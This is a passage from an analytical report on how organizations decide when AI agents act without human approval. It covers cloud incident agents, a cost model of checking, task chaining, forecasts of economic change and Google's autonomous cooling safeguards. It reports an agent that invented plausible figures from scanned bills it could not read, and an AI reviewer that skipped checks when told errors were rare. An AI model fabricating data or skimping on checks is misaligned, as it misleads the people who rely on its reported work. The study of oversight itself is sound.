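The providers began to relax these limits in mid-2026. In autumn 2025 Microsoft stated that its agent would by default never change a customer's Azure systems without explicit human approval. In March 2026 approval was still the default, both in the agent's general setting and in its response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of incident. No plan could give the agent more freedom to act than the general setting allowed.

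By June Microsoft had reversed the default for response plans, so new plans let the agent act alone unless the customer chooses otherwise. The general setting still requires approval by default, but it now applies only to plans without their own setting. An administrator who grants write access and accepts the defaults therefore gets an agent that acts on live incidents without asking for approval.

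Even with approval turned on, the agent asks only before changing Azure infrastructure. It sends emails and posts messages to staff without asking, unless the customer adds further controls.

Amazon moved later and less far. AWS had advised customers to give the agent only the read permissions needed for investigations. On 23 June 2026 it created a set of permissions for changes that an operator approves, according to its *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, and on 25 August it let the agent make such changes. Every update to the agent's permissions that Takayama had followed before then added only read access.

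Companies that let agents write much or most of their code still tend to keep a person in control of production, though this default began to change at Microsoft between March and June 2026. Coding agents went through the same change earlier, when they moved from suggesting lines to running whole tasks in a branch, where mistakes do little harm.

Microsoft gives conflicting advice about when an agent should act without approval. Its general guidance recommends requiring approval for all production incidents, and suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on the kinds of fix that engineers always approve. Its guidance on response plans also suggests starting with approval, but then recommends letting the agent act alone in the most serious outages and requiring approval for minor ones. Tran and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of downtime during peak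 sales costs Amazon up to $100 million, which is a reason not to wait for approval. But a wrong change to a failing system could prolong the outage.

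## Why checked analysis comes before unchecked action

Organizations in all five cases have to weigh the harm from waiting for a person against the harm from a mistake, but differences in the work change the result. Where a case has both an advisory use and one in which the AI acts, each cell lists the advisory use first.

| Case | Cost of checking | Cost of an error | Reversibility | Speed of feedback | Unmet backlog | Who answers legally |
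|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Minutes per alert, if the evidence comes with it | A missed intruder, or a server cut off by mistake | Easy for a locked account, impossible for stolen data | Hours to months, or never for set-aside alerts | Large, with many alerts never opened | The organization |
| Imaging | Low, since a radiologist reads the scan anyway | A late or missed diagnosis | Easy for the reading order, hard for a missed cancer | A biopsy result, or up to two years of follow-up | Queues, longest for non-urgent scans | The radiologist who signs the report, and the device's manufacturer |
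| Clinic | Low for a note, higher for a renewal that depends on lab results | A misleading record, or a harmful drug | Easy for a note, impossible for a dose already taken | Minutes for a note, weeks or longer for a renewal | Large among people without a doctor | The doctor who signs, with liability for AI renewals in dispute |
| Litigation | About 90 seconds per document, a few minutes per citation | Missing evidence, or a sanction | Possible for a missed document, hard for a brief already filed | Days with a random sample, months in court | None, but millions of documents and a deadline | The lawyer who signs |
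| Software | Minutes, with automatic tests | A bug, or an outage | Easy for code, uncertain for deleted data | Minutes for tests, hours in live use | Little for outages, which teams handle at once | The company |

Of the cases in the table, coding agents get the fastest feedback and their actions are the easiest to reverse, and they work alone for hours at a time. AI prescription renewals have neither advantage, and after seven months a doctor still approved each one. Five cases are too few to show which of the six features matters most, but a simple cost model suggests how they combine.

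### Three ways to handle a case

Suppose a person takes m minutes to handle a case and v minutes to check an AI's answer to it. The AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and a wrong answer that nobody catches costs L minutes of someone's time. An organization then has three options:

- A person does the case, at a cost of m.
- The AI does the case and a person checks it, at a cost of v + e·m, because the person redoes the cases the AI got wrong.
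- The AI does the case alone, at an average cost of e·L.

Checked AI beats manual work when v + e·m < m, which means e < 1 − v/m. Unchecked AI beats checked AI when e·L < v + e·m. If L > m, this means e < v/(L − m).

With m = 20, v = 5 and L = 520, the two limits are 75% and 1%. The last column of the table shows the time unchecked AI takes when an error adds 100,020 minutes, or about 208 working days.

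| AI error rate | Person alone | Checked AI | AI alone, L = 520 | AI alone, L = 100,020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 21 | 416 | 80,016 |
| 10% | 20 | 7 | 52 | 10,002 |
| 1% | 20 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 5.02 | 0.52 | 100 |

An AI that is wrong half the time is worth using if someone checks it, because the task then takes 15 minutes on average instead of 20. To be worth using alone, it needs an error rate 50 times lower, or 1%. At the higher loss, the highest acceptable error rate for working alone falls to 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 cases, while the limit for checked AI stays at 75%. As AI improves, it therefore becomes worth using with a check long before it becomes worth using without one. This favors analysis over autonomous action, because a person who makes the decision has a chance to check the analysis first.

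When L is no greater than m, AI alone is always the better choice. For example, if needlessly restarting a test server wastes one minute and an engineer would take 20 minutes to work out whether it needs restarting, a script should restart it.

Checking also makes no sense when it takes as long as the work itself. To check whether a spam filter sorted an email correctly, a person has to read the email, which is the work the filter was meant to save. If reading it takes five seconds and retrieving a wrongly diverted message takes two minutes, leaving the filter unchecked saves time as long as it errs in fewer than about 4% of cases. For the same reason, lawyers check only a sample of the documents their software sets aside.

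*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to professional work. Experts in 44 occupations compared AI work with a human professional's on tasks drawn from real jobs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a draft, so checked AI should save time if its error rate is below about 73%.

Patwardhan and colleagues counted a draft as a failure unless the experts preferred it to the human version. GPT-4o failed 87.5% of the time, and they calculated that using it, with review and repair included, was 0.87 times as fast as working manually. o4-mini failed 70.9% of the time and reached 1.02 times manual speed, while GPT-5 failed 61% of the time and reached 1.12 times. Without review or repair, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts.

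The speeds come from a formula, so they illustrate the cost model but don't test it. The failure rates are also harsh, because they include many GPT-5 drafts that graders found acceptable but weaker than the human's. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the formula leaves out the damage from such mistakes. These models are all old now, but Lijo points out that even an instant, perfect AI would make the work only 3.7 times faster if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft. As AI improves, checking takes up more of the remaining time, and an organization gains more by dropping the check.

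### When people check badly or wait too long

In the model, AI is free and a check catches every error. A running cost would add the same amount to both AI options, so it would make manual work more attractive but not change the choice between checked and unchecked AI.

Imperfect checking matters much more. If a person catches only 80% of the errors, checked AI beats manual work only when the AI's error rate, e, is below 12.5%, compared with 75% under perfect checking. If each uncaught error loses 100,020 minutes, the limit falls below 0.08%. These limits favor manual work too much because they assume that a person working alone makes no mistakes. If that person errs in 1% of cases, the 0.08% limit rises to nearly 5%.

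Lijo treats checking as a search in which a longer look finds more errors. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed error does as much harm as losing 600 minutes of work. To minimize the total loss, a worker should stop checking once the AI errs in fewer than about 0.85% of cases. While the error rate is above that threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but lets through as many errors as before, because the worker checks less.

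Trusting the AI too much makes the work look faster than it is. In this example, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the total time rises by 33.5 minutes when uncaught errors are counted as lost time. Trusting the AI ten times too little adds only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, a Claude Sonnet model that checked financial briefs written by a smaller model. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of a lookup and of an error, so the test shows little about how people behave.

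The person who decides whether to check an AI's work may not be the one who bears the consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between manual work, checked AI and unchecked AI, and an employer who cares only about the result. In this model, a small change in the worker's skill at checking can make them switch abruptly from one option to another, and a better AI can make some workers' output worse.

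In the cost model, a more accurate AI can leave the organization worse off if workers bear only part of the loss from errors. Suppose an escaped error loses the organization 520 minutes but the worker only 120. The worker gains by skipping the check once the error rate is below 5%, while the organization would want checks until it is below 1%. At an error rate of 6%, the worker checks and a case takes 6.2 minutes. If the AI improves to 4%, the worker stops checking, and the organization's average rises to 20.8 minutes, more than doing everything by hand. Lawyers who file unchecked citations may be making a similar calculation, since penalties are usually small.

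Waiting for a person to check can also cause damage. If that damage costs d, checked AI costs v + e·m + d, and unchecked AI costs less when e is below (v + d)/(L − m). With d = 200 and the other values as before, this limit rises from 1% to 41%. This is consistent with the security tools that contain a fast-moving attack without approval, and with Microsoft's suggestion that its agent act alone in the most serious outages.

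### The evidence needed to stop checking

An organization also has to know the AI's error rate, which it usually measures by checking the AI's work. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.005% takes about 60,000. At five minutes each, checking 60,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, and a team with ten cases a day would need more than 16 years to see that many.

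Even an AI good enough to work alone from its first day would spend a period under supervision while people collected evidence that it was reliable. Where errors are rare but very severe, few organizations would ever have enough records of their own to justify leaving AI unchecked. A vendor that pools results from thousands of customers might, which may be one reason antivirus products could act alone so early.

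### Chains of steps with one check at the end

Most jobs have several steps, and the AI's output at one step is often the input to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can have a person check each step, or let the AI complete a chain of steps and have a person check only the last output. If that output fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until the output passes.

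If a check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds at each step with probability q, retrying until it succeeds, a person spends an average of t/q minutes checking a single step. For a chain of n steps checked once per attempt, the average rises to t/qⁿ minutes because longer chains fail more often.

Suppose a workflow has five steps, each check takes 6 minutes, and failed work is redone and rechecked. At a 95% success rate per step, checking every step takes an average of 5 × 6 ÷ 0.95, or 31.6 minutes. Checking only at the end takes 6 ÷ 0.95⁵, or 7.75 minutes, even though 23% of attempts fail. At a 50% success rate, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only at the end takes 192, because only one attempt in 32 succeeds. The two methods take the same time at a success rate of about 67%.

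A firm can also split the work into shorter chains. If a person would need 20 minutes to do each step by hand, the cheapest arrangement changes as the AI improves:

| Success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Points where a person checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A person does all five steps | None | 100 minutes |
| 40% | AI does each step separately | 5 | 75 minutes |
| 55% | AI chains of two, two and one | 3 | 51 minutes |
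| 70% | AI chains of three and two | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 95% | One AI chain of five | 1 | 7.75 minutes |

A small improvement can remove several checks at once. In this example, raising the success rate per step from 49% to 51% cuts the checkpoints from five to three. Adoption of unchecked steps can therefore jump after a long period of little apparent change.

A chain can also include a step that a person does faster. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a person takes 6 minutes to do the middle step of three, while an AI that succeeds 30% of the time needs nearly 12 minutes of checking. If the firm compared each step separately, it would give that step to the person, and the whole job would take 35.4 minutes. Running all three steps as one chain takes 15.6 minutes, because nobody checks the middle step on its own.

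The model assumes that a failed attempt wastes only time and that the last check reveals any earlier failure. Both assumptions are nearly true for a coding agent working in a branch. Neither holds if step three deletes a live database, because the damage is done before anyone checks step five. The chain model therefore explains why agents can take dozens of unchecked steps while preparing a change, but it doesn't justify releasing the change unchecked.

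Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on data about which tasks people give to Claude. They looked at tasks in American occupations, which GPT-5-mini had put in a plausible order, and at business processes whose sequence of steps practitioners had documented.

AI-performed tasks tended to sit next to each other. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the documented processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled versions. Among similar tasks, AI was four to six percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did the step just before or after. Whether AI did the steps two places away made no clear difference. The researchers also expected less AI use where the steps suited to AI were scattered through a workflow, and found this in the documented processes but not in the occupations.

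These associations don't show that chaining caused the pattern, and the data can't show whether a person checked each step. An average run of 1.45 steps means that most AI use in this data stood alone, as it would if people mostly asked for help with one thing at a time.

### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result to the whole economy. Computing power and accumulated data keep lowering the cost of automation, while verification depends on human time, which does not scale. They divide work into four zones:

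| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can verify these in seconds. This fits the surveys, in which writing and editing are the most common tasks. As agents take on longer work, they expect firms to use them unchecked even where that is dangerous, because a firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the loss. In the cost model, this means the firm's L is smaller than society's.

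They also expect the number of people who can verify AI's work to shrink. Experts learn by doing routine work, so if AI takes it over, fewer juniors will become experts. Using one AI to check another may give false confidence because both can have the same blind spots.

This is a theory, and its bleaker predictions depend on verification staying laborious. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of that work better tools can remove. He ran six kinds of financial document work through four AI models and calculated how much of the output a person would have to read to keep the remaining errors within 1%. The person would have to read all of it if the tool gave no sign of its confidence, but only 49% if the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, even though this made the tool no more accurate.

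The remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups, so a firm that skipped checking half the output would sometimes have missed its target. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When the models summarized real filings, their stated confidence barely separated right claims from wrong ones, so a reviewer could not safely have used it to decide what to skip. Summarizing is among the most common uses of AI in the surveys.

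Automatic tests make software even easier to check, but people still review many changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more patches. It also describes experiments where people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A team whose agents triple their output must therefore find more reviewers, make each check easier or accept shallower reviews.

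### When delegation slowed people down

The cost model implies that handing a whole task to a weak AI can take longer than doing it by hand. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They hired 48 freelancers to do 16 computer tasks, three per task, and recorded their screens. The freelancers could use any tools, and 24.5% of the workflows involved AI.

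Three-quarters of the AI users turned to it for a single step, such as getting ideas for a logo, and worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. The rest relied on it for the entire task and were 17.7% slower, spending their time reviewing and debugging its work. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who delegated everything knew less about the task, which may explain part of the slowdown.

In the model, a 17.7% slowdown means that checking the AI's work and redoing the failures (v + e·m) took 1.177 times as long as doing the task without AI (m). If checking took half of m, about two-thirds of the AI's work would have needed redoing.

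The slowdown was measured on very few people, since a quarter of a quarter of 48 workflows is about three. The agents, which the researchers tested separately, also ran on old models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and they succeeded far less often than the freelancers. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. Because made-up numbers can look real, such errors raise v as well as e.

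These findings can go out of date quickly. METR reported in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. Lijo's reanalysis of the 246 coding tasks found that AI increased total hours by 24%, and he calculates that it could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. In METR's follow-up late that year, returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, though there were only nine of them and METR warned about selection effects. If the reversal is real, better models went from slowing this kind of work to speeding it up within a year.

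### Rival explanations

Survey wording explains part of the evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump in the Census figures to the new question, and task lists that leave out taking action skew results toward analysis. But wording cannot explain the default settings of cloud agents, the terms of Utah's waiver or the logs of what security analysts typed, because none of these came from a survey.

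When there is a backlog, the alternative to AI is that nobody does the work. This is the case for security alerts, non-urgent scans and patients without a doctor. It also explains why AI so often starts by sorting, since a ranked queue helps even when no one can reach the end of it. Backlogs don't explain AI scribes, because doctors were already writing their notes, and they explain little about coding agents. They would also lead us to expect security teams to let AI close the alerts they are too busy to open, yet more than half of the AI users in Prophet Security's survey had a person review every verdict.

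The effort of reorganizing work explains more of the cases. Wang and colleagues compared people's workflows with those of freelancers who worked without AI. The workflows were 76.8% aligned when people used AI for one step and 40.3% aligned when they delegated everything. Two freelancers working without AI matched each other 84% of the time, so using AI for a single step changed little. A scribe, a flag on a scan and a suggested line of code also fit into existing routines. Reorganization is a poor explanation for Microsoft's security software and the cloud providers' agents, where many teams keep approval on even though an administrator can turn it off in a moment.

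Staff resistance is consistent with events in Utah, where the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Security analysts were also often sceptical of AI verdicts. But such resistance should be strongest against tools that affect the most valued part of a job, and programmers quickly adopted agents that write their code. Physicians in the trials liked their AI scribes. Cloud providers, not their customers' staff, chose read-only access as the starting point. Catalini and colleagues even cite evidence that some employees use AI in secret and hide from their managers how much of the work it does.

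Liability is the best rival explanation in imaging, clinical care and litigation, where a named professional has to sign. It is weaker in security and software, where organizations kept human approval although no comparable rule required a signature. Liability also doesn't guarantee checking. Lawyers have signed briefs that cited invented cases, and a federal court has let software make the final choice of which documents are responsive.

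*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats liability as one more cost. It adds reliability, compliance and reputational risks to the price of using AI, and the AI replaces a person only if its total cost is lower than the person's, with risks included in both totals. The paper is purely theoretical. In the simpler model here, a fine or a lawsuit makes L larger, so the AI has to be more accurate before it can work alone.

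A legal ban, by contrast, applies no matter how low the error rate is. Before Utah's waiver, even a flawless AI could not legally have renewed a prescription there, and a flawless triage product in the FDA's class still could not remove a scan from the radiologist's queue.

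## What the pattern implies for the timing of large economic change

The cost model predicts that organizations will use AI for checked analysis before unchecked action, but not how long the move from one to the other will take. It could take a few weeks or thirty years.

### What would count as a large change

Two measures make the question testable. One is whether output per hour worked across the economy grows much faster than it has historically, say by 4% a year or more for several years. The other is how many whole functions organizations run without a person approving each case, as when an insurer's AI pays claims and people audit a sample.

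According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American businesses outside farming produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The Bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Within the quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau had put that rate at 3.6% a month earlier, so a single quarter is weak evidence.

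Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947, and some of the improvement came before businesses had generative AI. By this measure, large economic change has not yet arrived. At 2.3% a year, output per hour doubles in about 30 years, and at 4% it would double in under 18.

### The slow view

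The best-known argument for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They separate four things that people often run together:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
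- Innovation turns a method into products that people can use.
- Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new kinds of organization and new laws.

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan also gave each stage its own measure, from benchmarks for methods to economic indicators for the last stage. A jump in benchmark scores is therefore evidence only about the first stage, methods.

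AI adoption is slowest in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. In most of them, organizations still relied on simple, decades-old statistical models, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed to accurately predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection.

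Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, but it took more than two decades because developers could expand the driving only as far as was safe.

Reorganizing work is the slowest part of adopting a new technology. Factory owners who just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power station, once owners had redesigned factories around production lines.

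Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time spent using it. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to save a tenth of them. If they reached that level within five years and used the saved time equally well, productivity would grow about two percentage points a year faster, taking growth past 4%. Advisory AI could therefore produce large economic change, without AI that acts alone, if people used it for far more of their working hours than they did in 2024.

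### Replies and changes of view

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that their forecast never depended on AI progress stalling. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change it, because the delays come after model development, in deployment.

They also admitted that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a bias. They now think it has a real basis, because internet users in the 1990s waited years for cheaper computers and faster connections, and learned as they waited, while a new AI feature reaches everyone at once. They think immediate access has made diffusion only slightly faster, noting that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried its "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after their release. In a footnote, they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that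 this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) had added evidence on reliability in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They measured reliability as consistency, robustness to small changes, the models' ability to recognize their own mistakes, and whether failures were recoverable. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

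Consistency matters because two agents with 70% accuracy can need very different amounts of human checking. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 of 100 kinds of invoice, a company can let it handle those alone, but if it fails unpredictably on three invoices in ten, someone has to check them all.

Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, automated and used where stakes are high. Most of the cases fit this pattern. Spam filters act alone but do one narrow job. Utah's prescription renewals used a general model for a high-stakes task, but a doctor still approved each one. Microsoft's cloud agent is an early exception because it acts alone by default under new response plans.

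The critics' strongest argument is about whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay posted on a discussion forum, argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they adopt. Earlier technologies helped people carry out their decisions, while AI can make some of the decisions. The critic considers smartphones and search engines, which spread in years, a better comparison than the personal computer.

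On timing, though, the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. The critic disagrees with them more sharply about software. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but a year later AI was writing three-quarters of Google's new code. Narayanan replies that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it have not shrunk. If he is right, even instant coding would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive.

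The slow view is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core claim almost a tautology, and many years of contrary news might not disprove a forecast of change over decades.

### The fast view

The case for rapid economic change starts with how quickly AI's abilities are growing. METR tracks this growth with a time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI is predicted to complete with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes at 50% reliability. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, doubling about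 every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Given the trend, such an error would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

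Work inside companies is a harder test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a constant gap would delay the changes the fast view predicts by only a year and a half. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

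METR's new tests also included work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of tasks that a computer can mark, but this is harder when people disagree about the right answer.

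The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In the cost model's example, a case takes 20 minutes to do by hand and 5 to check. If any result below the professional's standard counts as a failure, the average case would have taken 24.5 minutes with AI in 2025, longer than working by hand, and would take 16.7 now. Steady improvement in AI can thus turn a useless tool into a useful one within a year, and adoption can jump if many firms reach that point together. Leaving the AI's work unchecked, however, requires a failure rate below 1%, and the best agent's is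 still 58.7%.

New firms could speed up the change further because they have no old workflows to rearrange. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) expects companies of 100 people to increasingly do the work of 1,000, with each employee directing many agents. It expects major changes as today's models spread, even if models stop improving now. Narayanan agrees that today's models are good enough to transform the economy, but he expects the remaining barriers to take a couple of decades to clear.

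A new firm still needs permission to operate, and it starts with no record of checked cases to justify leaving its AI unsupervised. Doctronic had no clinic to reorganize but still needed a waiver and a doctor's approval.

### AI research done by AI

Software is the field where AI already does core work, and AI research is largely software work. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, it could shorten the first two of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, and perhaps all of them.

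In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If coding were a third of the work there too, faster coding alone could not quadruple output, so either the estimate is much too high or AI is now doing a good part of the other work.

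Some of the remaining work is running experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In another test, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

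People are still better than models at choosing a direction. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better than the person's in 51% of cases, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, these figures overstate how well models would compare with researchers in ordinary work.

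Outside evidence supports the same conclusion but is hard to inspect. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it could support several interpretations. Mowshowitz writes that, by naive extrapolation, an AI able to design its own successor could be less than a year away.

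Faster research would not remove the delays that come after it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems among the obstacles automation must still get through. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not produce a sudden takeoff even in AI itself.

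When AI speeds up analysis, slower steps can quickly become the limit. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Progress then depended on how fast people could repair them, so much of the benefit was delayed.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

One AI system, which controls cooling in Google's data centres, has moved all the way from recommending actions to taking them. Cooling is a core operation for Google because its servers can't run reliably without it. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the AI was applying the settings itself.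 They reported about nine months of results, so direct control began in late 2017, one to two years after the recommendations did.

The operators prompted the change. They had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. In terms of the cost model, each decision took a lot of a person's time compared with what it gained.

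The AI now reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the energy use that would follow from different settings, and picks the best that satisfies its safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which together limit the damage from a bad decision:

- The system discards any action in which it has low confidence.
- It checks each remaining action against limits that the operators set, and the data centre's local controls check it again.
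- It monitors continuously for breaches of those limits and falls back to a neutral state if one occurs.
- Operators can take over at any time, and older fixed rules then run the cooling.

The other safeguards keep the AI in constant contact with the equipment and make any handover gradual.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than was physically possible, giving up some savings for safety. At launch, energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. These are the developers' own figures, and a single success is not evidence about the projects that stayed at the advisory stage.

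The conditions were also unusually favourable. Google built the system, ran the buildings and bore the losses itself, and sensors measured the results, so no one had to judge them. The system fits Narayanan's rule too, because it was automated and used where stakes were high but did only one thing.

### How case volume sets the pace

The cooling system makes 288 decisions a day at each site, so it collects evidence quickly. One site would need about seven months to reach the 60,000 error-free cases that the rule of three requires for an error rate below 0.005%, and several sites would need less time. For other work, the wait depends on how many cases arrive:

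| Cases a day | Time to show an error rate below 1% (300 cases) | Time to show an error rate below 0.005% (60,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | more than 16 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 600 days |
| 1,000 | less than a day | 60 days |
| 5,000 | less than a day | 12 days |

Two organizations with the same AI and the same standards could therefore start using it unchecked 588 days apart. A national payment processor could reach that point in under two weeks, while a regional hospital might take most of two years. This gives both views some support, since the first organizations to automate could move very fast and the rest could follow slowly.

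A high volume of cases helps only if someone can check them. Checking 5,000 cases a day at five minutes each would take 52 full-time reviewers, and a security team that can't keep up with its alerts doesn't have them.

The number of cases needed also depends on luck. An AI with a true error rate of 0.001%, five times better than required, would still have a 45% chance of making at least one error in 60,000 cases. After a single error, the organization would need about 95,000 cases in all to support the same limit.

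The table also relies on every case being a fair sample of the future, an assumption that often fails in real work. Twelve busy days may include no month-end, no holiday and none of the rare events that cause the worst losses. Five-minute readings from a mild autumn are nearly identical, and they are poor evidence about a July heatwave. Conditions also change after the test, for example when attackers switch methods or doctors start prescribing a new drug.

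Updates to the model may matter most. If a vendor replaces its model every four months and the organization restarts its count each time, a team with 100 cases a day would collect only 12,000 before the next version. That would support a limit of 0.025%, which is five times too high, so the team would never finish the test. A team with 5,000 cases a day would finish in about 12 days. Rapid progress in AI, the main reason to expect fast change, can therefore delay the evidence that smaller organizations need before they trust it. These organizations could keep an older model, rely on a vendor's pooled results, or accept a weaker standard.

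### Indicators that would separate the two views

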